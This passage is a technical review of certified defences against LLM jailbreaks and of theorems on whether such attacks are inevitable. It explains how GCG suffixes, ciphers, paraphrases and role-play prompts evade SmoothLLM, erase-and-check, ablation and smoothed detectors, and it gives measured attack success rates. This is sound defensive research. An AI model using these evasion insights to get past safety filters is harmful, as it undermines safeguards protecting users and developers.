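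The result is therefore a statistical guarantee for attacks like those measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random changes, and they tested only models with seven billion parameters. An attacker who knows the defence can look for wordings that survive typing errors, as a fluent story usually does. Coverage depends on how fragile the final prompt is, however many steps produced it, so the guarantee covers a chain of any length that ends in a fragile suffix but not a lone paraphrase that survives typing errors.

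### Random ablation

A smoothing defence can also hide most of the prompt. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) masks random words and expresses its radius as a share of the words in the text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps k randomly chosen tokens of the N in the user's text and blocks the model's attention to the rest. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The developer's instructions stay visible because the attacker cannot alter them.

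Suppose an attacker replaces r of the N tokens. If none of the replaced tokens is among the k that the model sees, the model receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. The probability of this is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

When the model receives 10 tokens out of 100, ρ is about 58% for 5 replaced tokens and about 0.06% for 50. The attack can therefore change at most about 42% of the votes by replacing 5 tokens, but nearly all of them by replacing 50.

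With two labels, the winning label is safe if its share of the votes is above one half after subtracting 1 − ρ. Against five replaced tokens, it needs more than 91.6% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote is safe only if ρ is above one half. ρ is 52% for six replaced tokens and 47% for seven, so the certified radius cannot exceed six.

Cheng and colleagues report much larger radii, but their proof does not support them. The proof requires the gap between the two labels' vote shares to exceed 2(1 − ρ), while their theorem requires it to exceed only 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by one. The table compares the reported radii with the largest that the proof allows and gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

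| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens. The model then receives any given token 70% of the time, so replacing one token could change 70% of the votes, and no certificate is possible under a majority vote. At settings where the proof allows a radius of six, the model receives too little of the prompt to answer most questions.

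After training Llama-3-8B to cope with hidden tokens, Cheng and colleagues found that keeping 70% of each prompt's tokens and hiding the rest cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless prompts fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. Two other automated attacks succeeded 0.8% and 1.5% of the time. The defence may well be useful, but these rates are test results and do not follow from the theorem. The theorem compares prompts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not added ones, and GCG works by adding tokens.

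### Worst-case robustness

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied robustness using both stronger attacks and certificates in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Their attack improves on GCG by searching through the complete defended system. On each of three small models, it succeeded at least 98% of the time against four deterministic defences. It succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests against SmoothLLM, and on 12% to 20% against two defences that mask or replace random tokens.

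Chen and colleagues doubt that the randomized defences are really so much better. The attack could add 20 tokens, which is enough to make a filter classify a harmful request as harmless, so true robustness should be low. They suspect that the randomness mainly makes successful attacks harder to find, much as spoiled gradients once did for image classifiers.

For the certificates, they used a language model as a detector of harmful prompts and smoothed it. One version masks each token with probability 0.1. As with the random deletions described earlier, if the detector flags a share p of the copies before an attacker replaces d tokens, it must flag at least

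p − (1 − 0.1ᵈ)

of them afterwards. When p is practically 1, the guaranteed share is 10% after one replaced token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four.

A majority vote would give a radius of zero. Chen and colleagues instead use the low threshold of the meme filter described earlier, about one flagged copy in 22,000. This allows a radius of up to four, but only if the detector almost never errs. If it misses 1% of the copies before the attack, the guaranteed share falls to zero at two replaced tokens, which leaves a radius of one.

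With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius on 50 requests from AdvBench was 2.02 tokens with random replacements and 2.00 with masks. Each certificate used a million noisy copies and holds with 99% confidence. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six of their configurations with a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average radius was zero.

Applying the low threshold also takes a lot of computation. If the detector flags one copy in 22,000, a program must check about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of getting at least one flag. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from a standard benchmark, but they do not claim to know the false-alarm rate on other prompts.

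They also certified a setting that resembles suffix attacks. They left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added padding at the end, and smoothed everything after those ten tokens. The average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens with random replacements. This radius counts replaced tokens within the padded region, so it does not mean that the detector withstands every suffix of six tokens.

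### A ceiling set by meaning

A better proof could raise the figure of 2.02 only slightly, because AdvBench requests are short and replacing a few tokens can make them harmless. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to eliminate a request's harmful meaning. A detector that always judges the meaning correctly therefore has a radius of at most K − 1. For "How do I build a bomb", replacing "bomb" with "shed" is enough, so K = 1 and a correct detector has a radius of zero. By the team's annotation, K − 1 averages 2.12 on the 50 requests, just above the certified 2.02.

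A detector can exceed this ceiling only by continuing to flag requests that have become harmless, as erase-and-check does when it rejects questions about bomb shelters.

When Chen and colleagues lengthened prompts by repeating each request five times, the ceiling on the certified radius, K − 1, rose to an average of 14.6, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.6. Their noise is equally likely to affect every token, whether or not the token matters, and it removes all of an attacker's replacements less often as their number grows.

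The same framework could in principle certify the language model's answers, using a judge to decide which are harmful. Chen and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice, so they certified a detector instead.

### Synonyms and distances between tokens

Masking damages a text more than necessary, so *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries to obtain larger radii by filling the masked positions with similar words. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. A program then makes 1,000 variants with synonyms in random positions, discards those whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

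Wang and colleagues, using ChatGPT-3.5, report average certified radii of 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. A plain masking method reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. These tasks do not involve jailbreaks, so the radii give no guarantee about harmful requests.

The proof also does not match the procedure. It assumes that once the program masks a word the attacker changed, the text is the same as it would be without the attack. This would be true if the program left a blank or guessed the word from its context, but it fills the gap with a synonym of the attacker's word, so the attack can still influence the text. Discarding variants causes a further problem because the bound applies to votes among all variants, not to votes among those that remain.

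Even a corrected proof would cover only the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could lead the language model to keep different words, which might count as several changes in the shortened text.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) refines the measure of distance between the original and altered prompts. Methods that only count altered tokens treat every replacement as equally severe, whether the new token is a near-synonym or unrelated. Discrete-continuous smoothing selects a random subset of the tokens and adds normally distributed noise to their embeddings. Its certified radius therefore limits both the number of altered tokens and how far their embeddings move, and it covers only attacks that stay within both limits.

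The method handles suffixes by placing dummy tokens after the request, so that adding a suffix amounts to replacing dummies. The total length stays fixed, so the certificate does not cover suffixes longer than the reserved space. The finer measure should help most against small rewordings. A cipher usually changes nearly every token, and the new embeddings need not be close to the old ones.

### The certificates compared

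In the table, "runs" means the number of times the filter or language model is run for one prompt. The masking and replacement methods need that many runs for certification.

| Defence | Alterations covered | Composed attacks covered | Runs | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, suffix | Up to 20 tokens added at the end | Repeated additions at the end, up to 20 tokens in total | 21 | 92% of harmful requests rejected |
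| Erase-and-check, scattered | Up to 3 tokens added anywhere | Repeated additions, up to 3 tokens in total | 166,751 for a 100-token prompt | 92% of harmful requests rejected |
| SmoothLLM | Suffixes that fail after k changed characters | Any that end in such a suffix | 10 in the example | 99.4% chance of a harmless answer if α = 0.8 |
| Random ablation | Replaced tokens | Replacements within the radius | 100,000 | At most 6 tokens with 10% kept, none with 70% kept |
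| Smoothed GPT-4o detector | Replaced tokens | Replacements within the radius | 1,000,000 | 2.02 tokens on average |
| CluCERT | Replaced words in a shortened text | None proved | 1,000 | 1.16 to 3.51 words reported, none for jailbreaks |
| Discrete-continuous smoothing | Replaced tokens, limited in number and distance | Replacements within both limits | Repeated sampling | A radius in two parts |

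By the additive rule, a radius of two covers a chain of two single-token replacements. Re-encoding, translating or retelling a request as a story changes far more than two tokens and also removes the original request that erase-and-check must find. Erase-and-check has the most useful guarantee of the group because it covers long additions with little overhead, and its only condition, the filter's accuracy on plain requests, is easy to test.

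### Tests with fluent jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks shared online are fluent text with no suffix to delete, and a few typing errors would do little to disrupt them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 such prompts, including role-plays, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases, from more than 40 public sources. They tested the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using another model as the judge.

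| Defence | Mean attack success rate | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |

The means are not very informative on their own, because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Results for the two weaker models show that neither defence solved the problem. The rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is just large enough to be unlikely by chance in a single comparison, but Pratap and colleagues made thirty and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

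For erase-and-check, the team deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, and the mean attack success rate was 13.16% at all three limits, as expected if no deletion exposes a plain harmful request. Some other results are harder to interpret. The success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check in place, even though a filter placed before a model can only block prompts. The rise must come from random variation in the model's answers or from a difference in how the team ran or judged the two tests.

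These results are consistent with the theorems, because the prompts do not meet the theorems' conditions. Pratap and colleagues used existing prompts unchanged, so the prompts were not designed to defeat either defence. An attacker's prompt can therefore fall outside these certificates even if the attacker composes nothing and does not know which defence is in place.

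## Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

The certified radii for language models may be small because the proof methods are weak, or because most inputs have adversarial examples nearby. If every model had such examples, better proof methods would do little to increase the radii. Several theorems give conditions under which every classifier has adversarial examples close to almost all inputs. These theorems apply to images and prompts only if those inputs meet the conditions.

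### Widening half a sphere

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. This setting is artificial, but it makes the proof short. The proof relies on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in high dimensions almost all of the sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it.

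On an ordinary globe, widening the southern hemisphere by a tenth of the Earth's radius, about 640 kilometres, gives a region that covers 55% of the surface. In 1,001 dimensions, the same widening covers 99.9%. If the sphere has radius 1, the squares of a point's 1,001 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.03. Nearly every point therefore lies within 0.1 of the equator, wherever the equator is drawn. By the isoperimetric inequality, any region that covers at least half the sphere, whatever its shape, will cover at least as much when widened as a half sphere widened by the same distance.

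Suppose a classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere. The points with other labels then cover at least half, and widening their region by a distance ε covers almost everything. The few points left over are safe, meaning that they have the label c and no change of up to ε gives them another. Safe points cover at most a share (π/8)^(1/2) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. Let V be the highest density of class c anywhere on the sphere, relative to an even spread. A random input from class c is then safe with at most V times that probability. So with probability at least

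1 − V (π/8)^(1/2) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels the input already or gives a different label to some point within distance ε of it.

With n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −5, and safe points cover at most 0.42% of the sphere. If V = 1, at least 99.6% of the inputs in class c are mislabelled or have an adversarial example. If V = 1,000, the formula gives a negative number, so the bound gives no information, as is the case whenever V is about 237 or more.

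### The premises of the sphere theorem

The case V = 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier mislabels at least half of class c before any attack. When V = 1, the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere, and the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere.

A fairer example has two classes that each fill one hemisphere. Then V = 2, and the bound is 99.2%. A perfect classifier exists, yet almost every input lies within 0.1 of the boundary. An attacker who pushes an input across that boundary turns it into a member of the other class, and the perfect classifier labels the new input correctly. Shafahi and colleagues still count this as an adversarial example because their definition compares the new label with the class of the original input. For pictures, the definition is reasonable as long as the changes are too small to alter what a picture shows.

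*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes another line of theorems, which count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved a general theorem of this kind in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They widen the error region, which is the set of all inputs that the classifier mislabels. If this region contains 1% of the inputs and the space has concentration of measure, widening it far enough covers half of the inputs, and widening it a little more covers nearly all of them. This stricter definition requires the extra premise that the classifier already makes mistakes, so the theorem does not apply to the perfect classifier for the two hemispheres.

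The premise about density matters most in practice. A class that evenly fills one thousandth of the sphere has V = 1,000, which is enough to make the bound in the example vacuous. Real classes of pictures probably fill a far smaller share of all possible pictures, since random pixels almost never look like a panda.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could avoid the bound by answering "don't know" on most of the space, although an attacker could then easily push inputs into the "don't know" region. This may be acceptable for a filter, because rejecting whatever it does not recognise still stops the attack.

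### Pixels and changed coordinates

Pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. For Euclidean distance, Shafahi and colleagues obtained the bound

1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is tiny for a colour picture with 150,000 numbers, since opposite corners of that cube are 387 apart.

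However, even slight limits on the pixel values make U enormous. If a class is spread evenly over all pictures with pixel values between 0 and 0.99, U is 0.99 to the power −150,000, a number with 655 digits, and the bound is vacuous until ε reaches about 15.5. Real photographs are much more constrained, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

A larger number of dimensions does not by itself make robustness harder to achieve. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same once distances are scaled by b, the factor by which the images' Euclidean lengths also grow. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136, with or without adversarial training. They attribute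 this partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

Another version of the theorem comes closer to text. It limits how many coordinates an attacker may change, but not how much each one changes, just as an attacker may replace a few tokens with any others. With k changed coordinates out of n, the bound is

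1 − 2U exp(−k²/n).

If U = 1, changing 20 of 100 coordinates gives a bound of 96%, and so does changing 200 of 10,000. The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the input's length, so the share of the input an attacker must change falls from 20% to 2%.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the result from numbers between 0 and 1 to any inputs whose parts are drawn independently (a product space), so it also applies to independently drawn tokens. Michel Talagrand's inequality, which Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) also use in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, can be used to calculate how many changes are enough. For inputs with n parts, if a region has probability q, the share of inputs at least t changes away from it is at most exp(−t²/n)/q. If a filter errs on 1% of prompts with 10,000 independent tokens, replacing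 up to 304 tokens can therefore turn 99% of prompts into ones on which it errs.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that an attacker can also find adversarial examples in product spaces in polynomial time, so a defender cannot rely on the search being too slow. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends this result to other distances, but notes that such attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

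The same caveat applies to text. A prompt of independently drawn tokens is gibberish, whereas each word in a real prompt depends heavily on the others. The theorem therefore describes filters for random token strings and gives no number for requests that people write.

### Measurements on real pictures

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether concentration of measure can explain the weakness of real image classifiers. The researchers looked for an error region that contains a realistic share of the pictures and takes in as few more as possible when widened. When the limit was on the change to each pixel, they enclosed dense clusters of similar pictures in boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted how many test pictures lay within the permitted change of that region. When the limit was on Euclidean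 distance, they built error regions from balls.

The table compares the results with the error rates under attack of networks that other researchers had trained for robustness.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Trained network's error under attack | Error under attack for the region found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 per pixel | 10.70% | 8.28% |
| Handwritten digits | Euclidean distance 1.5 | 20.00% | 2.12% |
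| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 52.96% | 29.21% |

In the first row, the network is close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration leaves a gap of about 24 percentage points unexplained. The true limit could be lower, because the search may have missed better regions. But a good error region is only a set of images, and training may be unable to find a classifier that errs exactly there. The team concludes that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are weak. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise says that concentration probably does not explain practical adversarial examples on its own.

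*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the estimate more realistic by restricting the search to error regions with many pictures whose correct label is doubtful, since real classifiers err most often on such pictures. Without this restriction, the search tends to place errors where they lead to the fewest adversarial examples, even if real classifiers rarely err there.

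Later networks closed much of the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network that labels 74% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. Its 26% error is below the 29.21% in the table, so 29.21% is evidently not a lower bound for all classifiers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the network still ranked first on the public RobustBench leaderboard in June 2026.

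The scaling study also predicts that larger networks and more data will raise accuracy under attack only to about 90%. From a small test, the researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked photographs no longer match their labels. The remaining 10% error at this radius would then come from perturbations that change what the image shows, and no classifier should be expected to keep the original label in those cases.

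### Data packed into small regions

People recognise most photographs despite small changes, which suggests that photographs violate some premise of the impossibility theorems. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, identified this premise as the one about density. They considered inputs in a ball of radius 1 and proved that if some classifier has an error of at most δ under Euclidean changes of up to ε, then at least one class has a fraction of at least 1 − δ of its inputs in a region of volume at most C exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. For n = 150,000 input dimensions and ε = 0.001, the exponential factor is about 10⁻⁶⁵.

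Pal and colleagues first called this property concentration, which is easily confused with concentration of measure. They renamed it localisation in their 2024 paper. A uniform distribution over the cube has concentration of measure, because most of the cube lies near any large region, but it is not localised, because it fills the whole volume.

Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes may be concentrated in the same small region. The 2023 paper also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class k has at least a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a region Sₖ, and at most a share γ of its inputs within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under changes of up to ε. This classifier assigns the label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, excluding any overlaps between classes, and these exclusions add at most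 γ to the error.

An example on the sphere from Pal and colleagues shows how this avoids the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. V is infinite for the first class, so the bound places no limit on robustness. Take n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the values at which every classifier seemed vulnerable, and a classifier that assigns everything within 0.2 of P to the first class. No change of up to 0.1 can cause a point in the first class to be misclassified. Points in the other class are at risk only within 0.3 of P, and less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰ of that class lies there, so the classifier is almost perfectly robust.

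Standard image datasets appear to have the necessary separation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images with different labels in four datasets and found that, apart from a handful of noisy examples, they were three to seven times the usual attack radius. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists. The measurement covers only images in the datasets, and a new image could fall between two classes.

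Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be hard to learn. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. In their experiments on data such as CIFAR-10, robustness depended mainly on the amount of training data. Other theorems concern particular kinds of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities to study networks with random weights, so it leaves open how robust a carefully trained network could be.

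The 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues proves that a robust classifier exists under any distance measure if the classes are localised and well separated, and the same construction works with edit distance. Separation is the difficult condition to meet for text. A harmful request can be one token away from a harmless one, and in the AdvBench requests annotated by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the distance averaged only about three tokens. At that distance, a filter that labels both versions correctly can keep both labels stable for only about one replaced token. Harmful and harmless requests may be far apart in meaning, but nobody has a distance measure for meaning that the proof could use.

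### Drawing out a behaviour with a long prompt

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that does not depend on distances between prompts. The theorem gives conditions under which a long enough prompt can draw out a behaviour. These conditions are stronger than the one in the theorem's popular summary, which requires only that the model give the behaviour a non-zero probability.

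They treat a model as a probability distribution P over texts and write it as a mixture of two parts:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. A score between −1 and +1 measures how good each sentence is. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. It also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable, meaning that for each further sentence drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ exceeds β on average.

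A prompt is then evidence about which part of the mixture is producing the text. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad part are its original odds, α/(1 − α), multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^β, which is about 148 when β = 5. If the odds start at one in a billion, five such sentences raise them to about 72 to 1, and the model's continuation then has almost the same distribution as under P₋.

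Wolf and colleagues show that some prompt lowers the model's average score to within τ of γ, and that it needs only about

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/τ) + log 4)

sentences. With α = 10⁻⁹, β = 5 and τ = 0.1, this is about five sentences. Making the bad part a billion times rarer still, with α = 10⁻¹⁸, raises the number only to about nine. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds between one and two sentences. Fixed instructions placed before the user's text help more, because the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to their length.

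To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter copy of Llama 2 to behave disagreeably and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat model. The fitted values predicted that the chat model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it changed after a similar number. The chat model's default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimate of β for the model before safety training was one-fifth as large. From this, they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

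The experiment supports the mechanism, but it relies on a stand-in for P₋, since nobody can extract the true bad part from a model. It also tests a manner of speaking. The attacking prompt consists of sentences that already show the bad behaviour. Such sentences are easy to write for rudeness, but an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon has no sample of them. Bad behaviour on other topics might work instead, but the theorem does not guarantee that P₋ contains the instructions or would give them accurately. The score also applies only to the next sentence, while a dangerous answer may need several correct pages.

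Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting the prompt's length is a possible defence. If log(1/α) were large enough relative to β, the prompt that the theorem guarantees would exceed the limit. But their formula gives an upper bound on the length required, so a shorter prompt might still work.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) instead applies the widening argument to the model's answers. It represents the model's response to a harmful request as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the possible answers. Points that give harmful answers a total probability of at least p form a harmful zone. If there are many harmful answers, widening this zone by ε covers most of the space, so most models drawn uniformly from the space would lie within ε of the zone. As with V on the sphere, the bound becomes uninformative if training concentrates models in a small safe area.

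The weak point of this theorem is that Su and colleagues assume, without proving it, that some rewording of the request can move the model's response a distance ε towards the harmful zone. A robust model is precisely one for which no rewording does this. They also assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible. Under these assumptions, the theorem gives how often a movement of ε is enough to reach the harmful zone. Their own change to safety training reduced the average attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests from 28.4% to 20.9%, so the risk they call unpreventable at least varies with the training method.

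In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) look for the cause inside the network. They study small changes to a prompt's embeddings that move the model from refusing towards answering without changing how it interprets the harmful request. They trace these changes to parts of the network and prove that, outside special cases, some of the contributions are non-zero almost everywhere. To rule out such changes, the remaining parts would have to cancel these contributions while still supporting useful answers. The result is conditional and covers only small changes to embeddings. It does not prove that a series of these changes would get the model to answer, or that the resulting embeddings correspond to any text.

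### A model that refuses everything

A model that gives the same refusal to every prompt has no jailbreaks, so it is a useful test of any theorem that seems to show that jailbreaks are inevitable.

The sphere theorem holds for a model that refuses every request. Its bound applies only to a class whose label covers at most half of the space. The label "refuse" covers all of it, so the bound does not apply to harmful requests, all of which the model correctly refuses. The only errors the theorem predicts for this model are refusals of harmless requests, and the model does refuse all of those.

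The same reasoning applies to some less extreme filters. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, which a filter can reject with little loss. If it rejects more than half of all strings, the bound again applies only to the harmless prompts, most of which might be close to a rejected string. This doesn't help attackers, who want a harmful prompt to pass. The theorem about error regions doesn't help them either if all the filter's mistakes are false alarms.

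For Wolf and colleagues, a model that always refuses has no bad part, so α is zero. Their other assumptions matter too. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.999999999 and otherwise produces a harmful sentence, regardless of the prompt or anything else that came before. Harmful behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem does not apply because this model has no lasting bad part. The probability of ten harmful sentences in a row is 10⁻⁹⁰, and longer runs are even less likely, whereas a mixture with a fixed α would keep producing long harmful texts at a rate close to α.

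The popular summary of the theorem is therefore wrong as stated. A behaviour can be drawn out in this way if the model tends to continue it once it has begun. Language models have this tendency because they learn from texts that mostly stay consistent in tone and purpose, and they need it to follow examples or keep up a style. A developer could try to remove the tendency for harmful behaviour alone, and Wolf and colleagues do not prove that this is impossible.

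Su and colleagues explicitly exclude a model that refuses every request by assuming that safety training does not make the model give every request the same response. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a model with a constant output has no direction that leads from refusing to answering, so it lacks the weakness they describe, but it is also no longer useful.

These theorems describe a trade-off between resisting attacks and doing useful work, but none of them measures it for a real language model. They do not establish whether blocking every jailbreak would mean refusing one harmless request in a million, which a developer would probably accept, or one in two, which would probably be too many.

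### Larger reachable sets

Composing attacks enlarges the set of inputs the attacker can reach, which can turn an empty bound into a strong one. On the sphere with n = 1,001 and V = 1,000, the bound is empty for one step of 0.1 but exceeds 99.999% for two such steps, which can move an input by 0.2. This is the same theorem with a larger ε. As ε grows, the attacker is more likely to have changed the correct label as well as the classifier's answer.

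The widening argument also requires that an attacker can move an input in every direction, which many compositions do not allow. The letter ciphers described earlier turn a request into at most 52 texts, however often an attacker applies them. A filter could undo each of the 52 possibilities and reject a text if any result is a harmful request. It would classify every encoded version of a request the same way, whatever the request's length. It would wrongly reject a harmless text only if the text happened to decode to a harmful request, which is very unlikely for texts of more than a few words.

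Composition makes no difference to the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, because the theorem already covers all prompts, including any that an attack language can produce. The argument from composition still requires a proof that every useful model gives a harmful output on some input. These results prove this only for models that meet their assumptions, and a useful model might not meet them.

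## Whether robustness over all inputs can be checked

No known theorem rules out a useful model that gives a harmless answer to every prompt, but the developer of such a model would still need to prove that it does. Ideally, a program could check whether any given model is safe on all prompts. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, shows that no such program can exist for some idealised models. One can exist for more realistic models, but it would take far too long to run on some of them.

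### Does a transformer accept any input?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) starts with the simplest question of this kind, which is whether a given transformer encoder accepts any text at all (the satisfiability problem). An encoder T reads a whole text and returns a single number, much as a filter does, and it accepts a text w if T(w) = 1.

Certifying a language model is at least as hard as checking whether an encoder accepts any input. Given any encoder T, we can build a model that gives a harmful answer when T accepts the prompt and refuses otherwise. No prompt gets a harmful answer from this model exactly when T accepts nothing. Conversely, a model f and a judge J together form a detector that accepts a prompt z when J flags f(z), and f is harmless on all prompts exactly when this detector accepts none.

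Sälzer and colleagues first proved that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of idealised encoders, so no program can give the right answer in finite time for every encoder in the class. These encoders take texts of any length, compute with exact numbers, and use attention that averages only the tokens with the highest score.

The proof turns tiling puzzles into transformers. A puzzle specifies a few kinds of tile, which tiles may be neighbours, and the first and last tile. It is solvable if tiles can fill a triangle of some size under these rules, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. A text can describe a tiling by listing its tiles row by row. For any puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that describe a correct tiling. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column, the third compares the tile with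 its neighbours, and the fourth collects the results. Tiling puzzles can encode the run of any computer program, with one row for each step. A program that solved the satisfiability problem would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

The problem stays undecidable without exact numbers, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every token some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues left that case open. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports that a later proof covers softmax as well, provided that there is no fixed limit on the number of bits. One source of the difficulty, according to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), is that transformers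 can test polynomial conditions on how often each token occurs, and no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

### Limits on length and precision

Limiting the text's length makes the problem decidable, because a program can try every text up to the limit. The problem's formal difficulty then depends on how one writes the limit, since complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the problem's description.

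If the limit n is written as a row of n strokes, an accepted text is no longer than the description, and running the encoder once confirms that it is accepted. The problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" can be checked quickly given short evidence. Sälzer and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. In binary, a limit of 100,000 takes only 17 digits, and an accepted text can be exponentially longer than the description. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems where checking the evidence for a "yes" may take exponential time. The choice of notation doesn't change the search that a developer faces for a model that accepts 100,000 tokens.

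Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. With this fixed-width arithmetic, satisfiability is decidable even for texts of unlimited length. The encoder can distinguish only finitely many situations, so any very long text it accepts contains a stretch that can be cut without changing the result. If the encoder's position signals repeat periodically, as they do in many designs, repeated cutting leaves an accepted text whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so a program can stop searching at that length. With arbitrary position signals, the problem is still decidable for fixed-width encoders, but Sälzer and colleagues proved that it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. This rules out a fast general method without any unproved assumption, whereas NP-completeness does so only if P and NP differ.

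### Small transformers and enormous inputs

Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other position. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. The result also holds with fixed-width numbers.

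The proof relies on counters. A small transformer can require its input to be a series of numbered blocks, such as 0000a, 0001b, 0010a and so on up to 1111, by checking that each number is one more than the previous one. With four binary digits, the text must have 16 blocks, and with 40 it must have about a trillion. The transformer can also compare each block with the block of the same number in the previous series, which lets it check the run of a machine with an exponentially large memory.

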